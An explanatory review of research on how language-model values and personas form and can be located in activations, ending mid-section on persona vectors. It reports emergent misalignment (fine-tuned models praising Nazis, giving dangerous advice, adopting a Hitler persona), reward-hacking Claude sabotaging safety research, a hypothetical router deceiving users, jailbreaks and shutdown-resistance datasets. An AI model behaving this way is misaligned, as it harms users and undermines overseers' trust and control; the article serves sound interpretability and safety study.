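# Where values and personas in language models come from, and whether they can be located inside the model

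## What it means to find a value or a persona inside a language model

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict text. Companies train these models further to serve as assistants, and the assistants behave as if they had values and a character. For example, they refuse some requests, make jokes, and either give in to an insistent user or hold their ground. Researchers increasingly study what inside the network produces this behaviour and which part of training put it there.

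Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) describes a user who wanted Claude, the company's assistant, to approve of their writing, and who eventually asked it to estimate their intelligence from the text. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flattered them excessively. The newer Claude Mythos Preview declined to give an estimate, explaining that it had too little information.

The newer model may have picked up that disposition from training data that Anthropic had added to reduce sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. An automatic classifier had found sycophantic behaviour in 9% of conversations in which people sought personal guidance, and in 25% of those about relationships. So the company constructed synthetic relationship scenarios, had the model answer each one twice, and had a separate copy of Claude grade the answers against its constitution, Anthropic's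 written description of how Claude should behave. Claude Opus 4.7, which also received this data, was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 in relationship guidance, and it improved on other subjects too. The new data may therefore have strengthened a general disposition that also affects how the model responds when asked to praise someone's writing. However, many things change between one generation of models and the next, and Anthropic grants that without a comparison model it cannot tell how much the new data contributed. Transcripts also cannot show what differs inside the network between a model that flatters and one that does not.

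### How training turns a text predictor into an assistant

Developers build assistants in stages. OLMo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example because the institute released the training data and intermediate checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) along with the final models.

Pretraining adjusts a model to predict each next token, which is a word or piece of a word, in a very large body of text. The resulting base model has no fixed character but can write many different ones. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a base model writing a story in which Linda needs a job recommendation from her ex-colleague David. David secretly wants the job himself and gives her a lukewarm recommendation. To write this plausibly, the model has to keep track of what David wants. A base model can also serve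 as a rudimentary assistant if the prompt looks like a dialogue. One early experiment used a prompt of fourteen sample conversations in which the assistant was helpful.

Midtraining continues the same prediction task on less text, chosen more carefully. OLMo 3's midtraining used 100 billion tokens weighted towards mathematics, code and question answering, and was followed by a further stage on long documents (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*).

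Post-training then produces the assistant. Instruction tuning shows the model example conversations. The set for OLMo 3 Instruct, the family's general chat model, has 2,152,112 prompts. Preference training shows the model pairs of answers and pushes it towards the better one, using 259,922 prompts. Ettinger and colleagues produced many of the pairs without human raters, by taking the preferred answer from a large model and the rejected answer from a small one. They had a GPT model judge others. Reinforcement learning comes last and uses a mixture of chat, mathematics and code, where a program can check many of the answers.

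*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gives token totals for OLMo 3 and for SmolLM3, a smaller open model:

| Stage | OLMo 3 7B | SmolLM3 |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 5.93 trillion | 8 trillion |
| Midtraining, including long documents | 150 billion | 3.2 trillion |
| Post-training | 45 billion | 37.5 billion |

Post-training thus accounts for less than 1% of the text in both cases, one reason many researchers suspect that it works mostly with material already in the model. The table also shows that developers use the stage names loosely, since SmolLM3's midtraining is about twenty times the size of OLMo 3's. The stages overlap as well. The OLMo team deliberately put instruction data and written-out reasoning into the midtraining mix, so its finished base model has already been trained on the kind of text used in post-training. A disposition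 found in such a base model may therefore not have come from ordinary human writing. OLMo 3 Instruct starts from a checkpoint that had already been instruction-tuned as a reasoning model.

### What researchers look at inside a model

Training changes a model's weights, the billions of numbers that define its computations and stay fixed afterwards. Researchers looking for traits or values mostly examine activations, the temporary numbers the model computes with those weights while processing a particular text.

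These models are transformers. A transformer converts each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, and sends it through a stack of layers. One part of each layer, attention, brings in information from earlier tokens. The other part, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP, works on each token separately. Both add their results to the vector instead of overwriting it, and this running sum is called the residual stream. Beckmann and Butlin (2026) give an example in *Where is the Mind?* using the words "Michael Jordan plays". Attention carries *Michael* over to the position of *Jordan*, and the MLP layers combine the two names into a representation of one person and retrieve the fact that he plays basketball. Attention then moves that fact to the last token, where the model uses it to predict the next word.

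Many properties of a text seem to correspond to directions in the residual stream. A direction is a vector *d* with as many entries as the activation *h*. If *d* has length one, the dot product *h·d* gives the activation's position along it. One can get a direction for flattery by averaging the activations over flattering answers and subtracting the average over plain ones. The idea that such properties lie along straight lines is a working hypothesis, but it has held up often enough that most of the field builds on it.

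A probe is a simple formula for reading a property off an activation, typically *w·h + b*. Researchers fit *w* and *b* to labelled examples until the result separates, for example, activations that precede flattering answers from those that precede frank ones. In steering, the experimenter changes the activation while the model writes, replacing *h* with *h + αd*, and observes how the text changes. The number *α* sets the strength of the push. Because the size of activations varies considerably during training, *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) scales the push to the average size of the residual stream, which keeps a given strength comparable across checkpoints.

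Unlike probes and averaged directions, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not require the researcher to choose a property in advance. It is a separate network that learns to rebuild activations by combining a few entries from a large dictionary. It first computes *z = σ(hW_enc + b_enc)*, a long list in which almost every number is zero, and then rebuilds the activation as *zW_dec + b_dec*. The SAE learns the *W*s and *b*s, while *σ* is a fixed function that helps keep most of *z* at zero. Each position in *z* is a feature, and the matching row of *W_dec* is that feature's direction. People usually name a feature after the texts that activate it most. In a 2024 Transformer Circuits Thread paper, Anthropic researchers reported finding a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to fawning dialogue, much of it addressed to emperors and masters. When they set this "sycophantic praise" feature to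 five times its highest observed value, Claude lavishly praised a user who claimed to have invented the phrase "Stop and smell the roses".

A neuron is a unit in an MLP that computes one number from the residual stream and writes back to it along one fixed direction. Neurons are part of the model, whereas a dictionary of features depends on the SAE's size and training data.

### Traits, personas, roles and values

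An assistant might refuse to flatter a writer because of a trait, such as bluntness, or a role set by the prompt, such as a stern editor. The refusal might also come from a persona, meaning a whole character that the model enacts from one conversation to the next, or from a value, such as ranking truthfulness above the user's comfort. These distinctions are useful, but researchers use "trait", "persona" and "role" interchangeably and have not agreed on a definition of any of the three.

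Several papers acknowledge this and then adopt a definition that suits their experiment. Moskvoretskii and colleagues treat a persona as any behavioural disposition that they can describe in words and score with a rubric, and their four "personas" are evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous. *LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026) defines a persona as a consistent set of tendencies across responses, such as agreeing with the user, and distinguishes it from the prompt that elicits it. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter definition, in which a persona is whatever persists across one speaker's documents, including traits, values and style. The speaker may write formally at work and casually to friends, but their values must stay the same. Beckmann and Butlin's definition is the strictest. It requires a stable profile that one can identify again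 in a new context and interpret as a character with broadly coherent beliefs, values and traits, which excludes many of the roles a model can play.

Small inconsistencies in a model's behavior show the gap between a role and anything deeper. In the role-play tests of *The Assistant Axis* (2026), Meta's Llama 3.3 70B readily adopted the human role a prompt assigned and introduced itself as a researcher, but when asked directly, it usually still identified itself as a language model.

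A finding that "personas" form early in training may concern only the dispositions to be rude or to agree with people. In that case, it would not show that anything like the Assistant, the default character that answers users, exists at that point. Moskvoretskii and colleagues note that their analysis covers only traits.

Values need separate treatment because they concern what a model or a character treats as worth choosing, and manner of speech is a poor guide to that. Minder and colleagues measure values through dilemmas. In one, an AI discovers fabricated results in the trial of a life-saving drug. It must either report them, which counts towards truthfulness, or keep quiet so that patients retain access, which counts towards care. Even a clear measurement does not settle whose value it is. Beckmann and Butlin describe an experiment by Gilg and colleagues with a direction that tracks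 how much a model likes a task. In the default assistant, the direction was strongly active for creative writing and weakly active for writing a phishing email. Under an evil persona, it became strongly active for phishing. The direction apparently tracks the preferences of whichever character the model is enacting, so finding it does not show what the model prefers across all characters, if it has such preferences.

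### What "origin" can mean

To ask where a disposition comes from is to ask at least three things.

To study when a representation first appears, researchers run the same test on successive checkpoints. Moskvoretskii and colleagues, for instance, could extract working directions for some traits from OLMo 3 within the first 0.22% of pretraining. The representations may well have formed earlier, because the method needs a model that can already write coherent text. Even checkpoints that seldom expressed a trait when prompted could yield directions that steered as strongly as those from later checkpoints, so a model may represent a trait well before it displays it reliably.

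Another question is which data produced the representation. Knowing the training stage may not narrow this down much, since even OLMo 3's instruction-tuning set draws on some twenty sources, from real user chats to logic puzzles. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) treats stage and data as separate problems. It measures sycophancy after each major training stage in three open models, then scores the post-training datasets by how strongly their texts activate a sycophancy direction. The highest scores all went to instruction-tuning datasets. The paper presents this only as suggestive evidence, because a text can activate a direction without having helped to form it. Firmer answers require training a model again on different data. Minder and colleagues did this with models of 3 billion parameters, adding the same moral reflections either from the very start of pretraining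 or only near its end.

Later training may create a new representation or redirect one that already existed. Sun, Jun and colleagues (2026) describe an apparent case of redirection in *No Matter Who You Are*. They used SAEs to find directions that track whether the text addresses somebody, and found them in both base and post-trained models. In the post-trained version of Google's Gemma 2 9B, pushing along one of these directions raised the model's score for validating people whom an online forum had judged to be in the wrong. The score rose from 0.50 to 0.81, whereas the same kind of push in the base version left it at 0.04. The base model seems to have already represented whether someone was being addressed, and post-training seems to have linked this to pleasing them. The contrast between base and post-trained models is less clear in Llama 3.1 8B. Suppressing a similar direction in its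 base version reduced how often it abandoned correct answers under pressure, from 48% to 29%. Some of the link between addressing a person and yielding to them may therefore predate post-training.

### What "location" can mean

Claims to have located a trait or value also come in three strengths, and papers do not always make clear which one their evidence supports.

The weakest claim is that one can read the property from the activations. A successful probe shows this. But a network carries much information that plays no part in a given decision, and a probe may detect something that merely accompanies the property. A probe for flattery could be detecting that the user wants praise, which would be just as visible in the activations of a model about to refuse to give it.

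A stronger claim is that changing the activations changes the behaviour, which steering can test. A positive result shows that the direction is connected to the output, but not that it causes the model's normal behaviour. Steering a feature to five times its highest observed value puts the model in a state that the researchers never saw it enter by itself. The researchers who found the sycophantic praise feature also forced a feature for hatred and slurs to twenty times its maximum, and Claude alternated between racist abuse and disgust at its own words. They cautioned in the Transformer Circuits Thread that this did not mean the model would say such things in normal operation.

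The strongest claim is that the model uses the representation to produce the behaviour. The natural test is to remove the representation. If the behaviour depends on a direction, it should weaken when the model can no longer write along that direction, while unrelated abilities survive. Sun and colleagues removed such directions by replacing every weight matrix *W* that writes to the residual stream with *W − (Wdᵀ)d*, which deletes the component along the direction *d*. In most cases, the models became worse at working out who was speaking to whom in a group conversation. This is evidence that the models use these directions to recognise an addressee. The evidence linking addressee recognition to sycophancy comes mostly from steering, so the paper supports a weaker claim about sycophancy.

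Removing a direction can also mislead researchers, because a behaviour may have more than one cause. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) reports that different kinds of social pressure produce sycophancy by activating different directions inside the model, one set for flattery from the user and others for pressure to agree with a group. Deleting a single direction might therefore stop a model from giving in to flattery but not from agreeing with a majority. A researcher who tested only group pressure would then wrongly conclude that the direction had no effect on sycophancy.

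The answer to where a value or persona comes from depends on which of these claims one means. To say that a representation appeared early and survived, one has to decide when two directions from different checkpoints count as the same representation. Moskvoretskii and colleagues compared their earliest directions with those from the end of pretraining and found a cosine similarity of about 0.3, where 1 means identical and two random directions in so large a space would score close to 0. By this measure, the early and late directions are related but mostly different. They look much more alike when used for steering, since the early directions still push the finished assistant towards the same traits. Neither measurement shows whether the finished assistant uses what the early checkpoint contained.

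## The theory that post-training selects a character learned in pretraining

According to one influential theory, post-training mostly selects and refines one of the many characters a base model can already write. If so, an assistant's values come largely from characters in the pretraining text, and a training example matters mainly for what it implies about the character who is answering.

### Predicting a text by modelling its author

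Andreas (2022) gave an early version of the argument in *Language Models as Agent Models*. People's beliefs and aims shape what they write, so knowing something about the writer helps to predict the next word. Suppose a text begins by presenting the best evidence that rutabagas are sentient. Few people believe this, but to continue the text plausibly, a model has to work out what else someone who does would think.

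Andreas claimed that a language model predicting text sometimes forms a rough, partial representation of the author's beliefs, desires and intentions, and that this representation then affects what the model writes. A toy experiment illustrates both claims, using an imaginary encyclopedia with three types of author. A-type authors believe one set of propositions, B-type authors believe another, and O-type authors believe everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Andreas generated 10,000 articles of ten propositions each, with no information about who wrote them, and trained a small language model on them.

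About a third of the articles the model then wrote were consistent with an A-type author and another third with a B-type author. A linear probe on the model's internal state at the fifth token identified the author type with 98% accuracy. When Andreas started the model from the average state for A-type articles, it wrote A-type text 89% of the time. The model's articles contradicted one another, so the model as a whole had no consistent view of the toy world, although the individual authors it imitated did.

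Also in 2022, the pseudonymous writer janus proposed thinking of such models as simulators, comparing them to the laws of physics, which govern how people behave but have no goals themselves. Similarly, a network trained only to predict text can produce a character who wants something, and just as readily produce that character's enemy. Beckmann and Butlin credit this framework with the insight that models work by adopting roles, and describe the persona selection model as a newer theory prompted by later experiments.

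### What the persona selection model claims

Marks, Lindsey and Olah, all at Anthropic, named and set out the persona selection model in February 2026. They argue that a model learns during pretraining to portray real people, fictional characters and AI systems, which leaves it with many hypotheses about what an assistant in a dialogue might be like. Post-training makes some of these hypotheses more likely and others less. The traits of the resulting Assistant largely determine how the post-trained model behaves. They recommend predicting the effect of a training example by asking what sort of person would give the answer it contains.

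Marks and colleagues base part of their case on behaviour that developers had no evident reason to train. In one example they report, a Claude model told Anthropic employees that it would deliver snacks in person and that it was wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. In another, researchers wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's reasoning, using a phrase about not revealing a secret goal. The model continued that the goal was making paperclips, a stock example from stories about AI takeover. Post-training is unlikely to have rewarded that goal, so it probably came from pretraining text. But the researchers had supplied the idea of a secret goal, so the example is better evidence of which stories the model draws on than of what it would pursue by itself.

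The theory allows for substantial changes in post-training. For instance, no character in the pretraining text knows Anthropic's format for calling software tools, so the model has to learn it in post-training. The Assistant also doesn't have to be one consistent character. Post-training leaves a range of possible Assistants, and the conversation narrows that range further. This would explain why a prompt containing many examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests can lead a model to comply with another.

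The model can also stop portraying the Assistant. Anthropic found that when a user sent Claude Opus 4.5 only the word "prompt" in curly brackets, it continued what looked like a Python script. Marks, Lindsey and Olah leave open how much of an AI assistant's behavior the Assistant's character explains.

### Post-training as Bayesian updating

The theory has a compact mathematical form. Let *c* be a possible character for the Assistant, *x* a user's request and *y* the answer in a training example. Bayes' rule gives

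*P(c | x, y) ∝ P(c) · P(y | x, c)*

After training on an example, the probability of a character is proportional to its earlier probability multiplied by the chance that the character would have given the answer in the example. Suppose there are only three candidate characters and the training example is insecure code that nobody asked for. The numbers here are invented.

| Character | Before | Chance of writing the code unasked | Product | After |
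|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.0009 | 6% |
| Careless | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.0040 | 27% |
| Malicious | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.0100 | 67% |

The malicious character started as the least likely of the three and ended as the most likely because it was 500 times as likely as the honest one to write that code. If the user had instead asked for insecure code to show to a class, all three characters would probably have supplied it. With chances of 0.90, 0.92 and 0.95 of doing so, their probabilities would end at about 90%, 8% and 2%, almost exactly where they started, so the code would be almost no evidence of bad character.

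Taken literally, the calculation predicts too large a change. A second independent example of unrequested insecure code would raise the probability of the malicious character to 96%, and thousands of examples would raise it to nearly 100%. Yet models trained on thousands of such examples still give acceptable answers most of the time. This may be partly because the examples resemble one another, so each adds less evidence than an independent one would. A malicious character might also behave well in many conversations, and the list of candidates leaves out someone who writes bad code but is otherwise decent. More basically, training adjusts weights step by step and does not apply Bayes' rule. Anthropic's researchers themselves consider it somewhat too strong to say that fine-tuning simply conditions the original predictive model on new evidence. The calculation is most useful for predicting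 the direction of a change.

### Emergent misalignment

The best-known result that the theory tries to explain is emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues reported in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and other models on about 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code containing a security flaw that the user had not asked for and the answer did not mention. They then tested the models on open-ended questions unrelated to code, such as how to make a quick buck or what the model would wish for. On eight selected questions, the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about a fifth of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. The fine-tuned models praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice, as Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) recount in *Conditional misalignment*.

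Betley and colleagues also trained models on two control datasets. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that users asked for it and gave a legitimate reason, such as teaching. Neither produced broad misalignment in the original tests. The second control is more informative because its answers were identical to those in the harmful dataset, so exposure to flawed code cannot explain the difference by itself. This result fits the calculation above quite well.

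The size of the effect varies, and according to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), it was most pronounced in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. Other kinds of bad data also produce it. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested models fine-tuned on medical, financial and sports data. It sampled eight answers to each of 168 prompts from outside those subjects, and the models gave misaligned answers 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of the time, respectively.

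Researchers have also looked for the proposed character inside the network. Marks, Lindsey and Olah cite a "toxic persona" feature that is more active in misaligned versions of GPT-4o. But how often the bad character appears depends on the context. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to at most about 2% of the standard questions. With a system prompt (an instruction that precedes the conversation) to format its answer as a Python string, the rate rose to 43.3%. Under the same prompt, the rate was still 31.2% when only 20% of the training data was insecure code.

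The control with legitimate requests had a similar hidden effect. GPT-4.1 models trained on it looked aligned on the standard questions but gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the questions were wrapped in text about preparing materials for a class. GPT-4o showed almost no such effect. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that models can learn "conditional personas", characters that appear only when a prompt resembles the training data. The persona selection model allows for this, since it holds that context can affect which Assistant appears. But it does not predict that a request for a Python string will bring out a malicious Assistant when an ordinary question does not.

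### Inoculation prompting

If the harm comes from what an example implies about the Assistant, developers should be able to prevent it by changing the example's context. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) did this in *Inoculation Prompting* by adding a system prompt that asks for the unwanted trait during training, then removing it. In their simplest experiment, they trained GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and all capitals. Without any extra instruction, the model learned both habits. When each training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often used capitals.

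Tan and colleagues then added "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the insecure-code training examples. The resulting model still wrote insecure code, but it gave far fewer misaligned answers to other questions. The same prompt also reduced misalignment from training on a dataset of unpopular aesthetic preferences, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, which causes emergent misalignment even though nothing in it is harmful. The researchers suggest that the model infers ill intent from these tastes and that the prompt already accounts for it. A similar-looking prompt that described a code-writing model but did not mention flaws gave no protection, so the meaning of the instruction matters.

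Training Claude to cheat on coding tasks also led it to sabotage safety research and express a desire for world domination. Anthropic stopped these other behaviors with the same method, by explicitly asking Claude to cheat in the training prompts. Marks and colleagues compare the model trained without that request to a child who learns to bully, and the model trained with it to a child who learns to play a bully in a school play.

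Inoculation has a simpler explanation that doesn't involve characters. Training penalises a model by *−log P(y | x)*, which is small when the model already expects answer *y* to prompt *x*. An instruction to speak Spanish makes a Spanish answer less surprising, so there is less pressure to change the model's behaviour everywhere. Tan and colleagues favour this mechanism, and one of their experiments supports it directly. They taught a model that "Alice" answers in capitals and "Bob" answers in Spanish, and prompts that relied on these associations worked as inoculation only after the model had learned them. An expected answer should change the model little under both this explanation and Bayesian updating, so the success of inoculation does not favour personas over the simpler explanation. Inoculation also works on capital letters, which suggests that it is a general property of fine-tuning.

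The failures of inoculation prompting are harder to reconcile with a model that reasons sensibly about character. Dubiński and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 models inoculated with the "malicious, evil" prompt also became misaligned under innocent prompts, including "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". The innocent prompts had no such effect on the original model or on models trained on secure code. In another experiment, the inoculation prompt told the model to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. An instruction never to adopt unexpected characters then brought back the character that the prompt had suppressed. The models seem to have learned, at least in part, an association with the prompt's wording, because a model that inferred the Assistant's character from the prompt's meaning would not respond this way.

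### Archaic bird names and other weird generalization

The suppressed character was Adolf Hitler, from a second project by Betley and colleagues on what they call weird generalization. They trained GPT-4.1 on 90 questions with answers that matched Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer. Many people like Wagner, but together the answers describe only Hitler. The 90 questions all asked for the same unusual answer format, and they were mixed with about 3,000 ordinary examples. When a later question used that format, the model often behaved like Hitler, and in a replication by Dubiński and colleagues it gave his name as its own 31% of the time.

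In another experiment, Betley and colleagues trained a model to use archaic names for birds. It then answered unrelated questions as though it were living in the nineteenth century, claiming, for example, that the United States had 38 states. In Bayesian terms, even a modest number of examples favours a nineteenth-century speaker, because such a speaker is fairly likely to use these names and a modern one is very unlikely to.

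This result is useful because using an old name for a bird is not immoral. The loss of safety training during fine-tuning could explain the insecure-code result, but it would not explain a nineteenth-century view of the United States. The model must have connected the names to a period, but it is less clear that it inferred a person. It may have inferred only that it was continuing an old document, in which both the bird names and the number of states would be out of date. The two inferences are hard to tell apart in a purely predictive model, and the persona selection model depends on the inference of a person.

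A third experiment involved the Terminator, a killer robot in the first film of the series and a protector in the second. A model trained on the good Terminator's behaviour acted like the evil one when told that the year was 1984, the setting of the first film. None of these training examples showed the evil version, so the model must have learned it earlier.

### New representations, or a new link to an old character

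On one rival account, post-training builds much of the Assistant's character from new material. Post-training does add some features. In one comparison that Anthropic cites, under 1% of features were specific to the post-trained model, and these often concerned refusal, false information, questions about the model's emotions or the markers that divide a chat into turns. The small percentage is weak evidence against this account, because a few features can matter a lot and refusal is one of the most noticeable things assistants do. Marks, Lindsey and Olah also caution that representations inherited from pretraining may be easier to interpret with current methods, which would make inheritance look more common than it is.

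There is good evidence that at least some components of the Assistant's character are learned in pretraining. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that probes detect emotion in text as accurately in base models as in instruction-tuned ones, although post-training rearranges the representations. The Assistant Axis, a direction that separates the Assistant from other roles, also has a counterpart in base models. Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude from their early trait directions that post-training draws out existing personas rather than installing new ones. All three findings concern the components of a character rather than the whole. The measurements would look much the same if a developer had combined inherited representations of warmth, caution and expertise into an Assistant that no pretraining text describes.

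In a second rival theory, the character comes from pretraining, but post-training has to attach it to the assistant role. Evidence for this comes from models that Minder and colleagues trained on moral reflections from the start. At the end of pretraining, such a model scored 52.1% on a test of the intended values, against 49.3% for an ordinary model, a difference that could easily be chance. Most of the gap appeared only after post-training that linked the intended persona to the assistant. The model seems to have learned a character from the early data that it did not yet use when answering. Marks, Lindsey and Olah could accept this as a form of selection, but the practical consequences differ. If a model has to learn the link separately, it may contain an excellent character and still not act on it.

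The link may also form without any dialogues in the fine-tuning data. *Story Imprinting* (2026) reports that assistants can pick up traits from third-person stories about human characters who resemble them.

### From the masked shoggoth to the operating system

Another objection is that the network may have goals of its own, separate from those of the character it plays. A popular cartoon shows a language model as a shoggoth, a shapeless alien creature from horror fiction, holding up a smiling mask that represents the Assistant. On this view, the network plays the Assistant for its own reasons and could one day stop. We would then learn little about the most dangerous behaviour by studying the Assistant.

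At the other end of the range that Anthropic's researchers describe, the network is like an operating system running a simulation, and only the simulated characters have goals, not the network itself. Post-training may add simple machinery, such as a filter that blocks sexual content, without creating a new agent.

An intermediate possibility is a router, a simple mechanism that chooses which character to show. Suppose a model can portray Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Its developers train it to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to portray an Alice who lies, or it could usually portray Alice and switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Bob does not know about the 2024 Olympics, so the system would deceive its users without either character lying, and someone who examined only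 the characters for dishonesty would miss the deception.

The hidden agent might also be human-like. The model could portray an actor who is playing the Assistant. Or there might be no hidden agent, and the model might be writing a story in which a helpful assistant is slowly corrupted. The Assistant would then have no bad intentions to find until the story reached that point.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah give two reasons to expect most goal-directed behaviour to come from personas. First, post-training seems mostly to draw out abilities that a model already has. Second, once a model can portray characters with all kinds of goals, adapting one of those characters should be easier than building a new agent. Neither reason is decisive. Marks, Lindsey and Olah cite an experiment in which small pretrained models appeared to learn to solve difficult chess puzzles from scratch during fine-tuning. Networks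 that start with random weights can also master chess and Go through reinforcement learning, with no human characters to draw on.

Assistants also make mistakes that no human character would. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed it in its reasoning, told the user it was incorrect, then said it was correct after all and apologised. Anthropic's researchers think the model was trying to portray the Assistant but had contradictory expectations of the character, who should be knowledgeable but also say no to simple arithmetic questions, perhaps because they look like tricks. They attribute miscounted letters to the network's limits, since an author cannot give a character knowledge that the author lacks. When a model complies with a harmful request because of a string of near-gibberish, they suggest that the string disrupts the portrayal, much as an author might write a character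 badly while drunk.

Each of these replies is reasonable on its own, but together they make the theory hard to disprove. If human-like behaviour supports it and strange behaviour counts as poor execution, little that an assistant does could count against it. The theory would be easier to test if its proponents specified beforehand which errors come from the character and which from the network.

### Whether the values belong to the network or the character

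The same distinction raises the philosophical question of what has an assistant's values, if it has any. The network itself is one of several candidates, but the argument from Andreas's encyclopedia counts against it. The network can portray people with opposite values, so there is no obvious reason to attribute either set to it.

David Chalmers argued in 2025 for a virtual instance, roughly the running process that carries on one conversation. Beckmann and Butlin propose two alternatives based on personas, which *This Is So Claude!* (2026) summarises. On the instance-persona view, the candidate is the part of a conversation during which the model stays within one persona. On the model-persona view, the candidate includes every stretch in which the same model enacts the same persona, even across separate conversations.

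These views differ on what happens when a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to abandon its usual restrictions, turns a polite assistant into a cruel one halfway through a conversation. On Chalmers's view, a single interlocutor has changed its character. On the instance-persona view, one candidate mind has replaced another, so the polite one never held the cruel one's values. On the model-persona view, the polite mind also continues in every other conversation where the ordinary Assistant is speaking.

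Both of Beckmann and Butlin's views require personas to be fairly distinct and stable inside the network, because otherwise there is no clear boundary between one character and the next. According to *This Is So Claude!*, the two philosophers think the evidence that personas meet this requirement is at an early stage, and they leave the question open. Interpretability could show whether such boundaries exist, but it could not by itself show that whatever lies within them has values in the full sense.

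### Observations on which the accounts differ

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) argues that the damage from fine-tuning on bad data depends on how similar a question is to the training data. If the fine-tuning had selected a malicious character, one might instead expect that character to appear across many subjects. Li and colleagues took 822 real user prompts that could plausibly receive a harmful answer and measured how far each lay from the average training prompt in the original model's activations. After fine-tuning, the closer a prompt was to that average, the more harmful its answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness of −0.73 across twelve combinations of model and dataset. They found no such pattern when they merely instructed a model to be evil, and they conclude that emergent misalignment is fundamentally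 different from a change of persona.

The correlation is impressive, but the method inflates it somewhat, because Li and colleagues averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the layer that worked best. A defender of the selection theory could also reply that an instruction to be evil is present in every conversation, whereas the training data are evidence mainly about conversations like them. Their experiment on format is harder for a defender to answer. Changing the format of the data but not its content, for example by rewriting the same bad advice as computer code, altered the amount of misalignment, and where it fell, it fell by an average of 52.5%. If misalignment depended only on the character the data implied, the format should have had much less effect.

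If the persona selection model is right, a person who reads a dataset should often be able to guess its side effects by imagining who would have written it. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes 6,575 small datasets that look mostly innocuous but induce one of eight behaviours, such as resisting shutdown or acting as if in the nineteenth century. One consists of everyday questions and answers, yet a model trained on it responds to criticism with repeated apologies. When machine-learning researchers read a sample of 64 datasets, they correctly named a behaviour that the data induced in 63% of trials, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. A leading language model was correct in 86%.

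The low human score is weaker evidence against the theory than it seems, because Ye and colleagues had searched for datasets with unexpected effects and had not asked anyone to reason about characters. Their collection allows a fair test because nobody designed the datasets with personas in mind. Researchers could predict the side effects from the implied author, from distance in the activations and from surprise, then see which method does best.

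Anthropic's researchers tested whether anything besides the Assistant has preferences by looking at how models continue text that the Assistant is not supposed to be writing. In the text, a human speaker says that a coin flip will decide between a dice problem, which Claude likes, and a script for poisoning a city's water supply, which it dislikes. The text stops just before the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the result that led to the dice problem 88% of the time and the result that led to the poisoning script 1% of the time. Over many versions of the test, its base model usually gave each result about a 50% chance.

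Post-training therefore changed what the model predicts even when someone other than the Assistant is speaking, which counts against the strictest operating-system view. The result is otherwise ambiguous. The network may have acquired preferences that match the Assistant's, the Assistant's traits may carry over into everything the model writes, or the model may have learned to tell stories that turn out as the Assistant would like. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need a case in which the network steers towards something the Assistant does not want.

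The accounts also differ on what should happen as post-training grows. If the Assistant is a lightly edited character from pretraining, much longer reinforcement learning should gradually make it less recognisable as one and make goals that belong to no character more likely. Marks, Lindsey and Olah say the theory did not seem to become a worse guide during 2025, when developers substantially expanded post-training, but they offer this as an impression, not a measurement.

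## Finding traits and the Assistant as directions in a model's activations

The persona selection model assumes that a network represents characters and their traits in some form that training can strengthen or weaken. Researchers usually look for these representations by comparing a model's average activations with and without a trait. *Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) largely automated this procedure. Other researchers have since used versions of it to locate the Assistant, combine traits and change how a model plays economic games.

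### How to extract a persona vector

The procedure in *PERSONA* (Feng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) takes only a trait's name and description as input. From these, a strong language model writes five pairs of system prompts, forty questions and a scoring rubric. One prompt in each pair tells the model to show the trait, and the other tells it to avoid the trait. For impoliteness, the first might call for harsh answers and the second for respectful ones. The questions can bring out the trait without naming it. One question for "evil" is about what to do with a neighbour's lost wallet that has a lot of cash inside.

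The model under study answers half of the questions under both kinds of prompt, and the researchers keep the other half for testing. An evil answer might be to take the cash and return the empty wallet. A judge model, often GPT-4.1-mini, scores each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait. Models sometimes ignore or refuse the prompt, so the researchers discard answers that don't show what the prompt asked for. In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang (2026) keep a pair of answers only if the one with the trait scores at least 50 and the other scores below 50.

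For each remaining answer, the researchers record the residual stream at a chosen layer and average it over the answer's tokens. Call this average *h(x)* for an answer *x*. With *n⁺* answers that show the trait and *n⁻* that do not, the persona vector is

*v = (1/n⁺) Σ h(x⁺) − (1/n⁻) Σ h(x⁻)*

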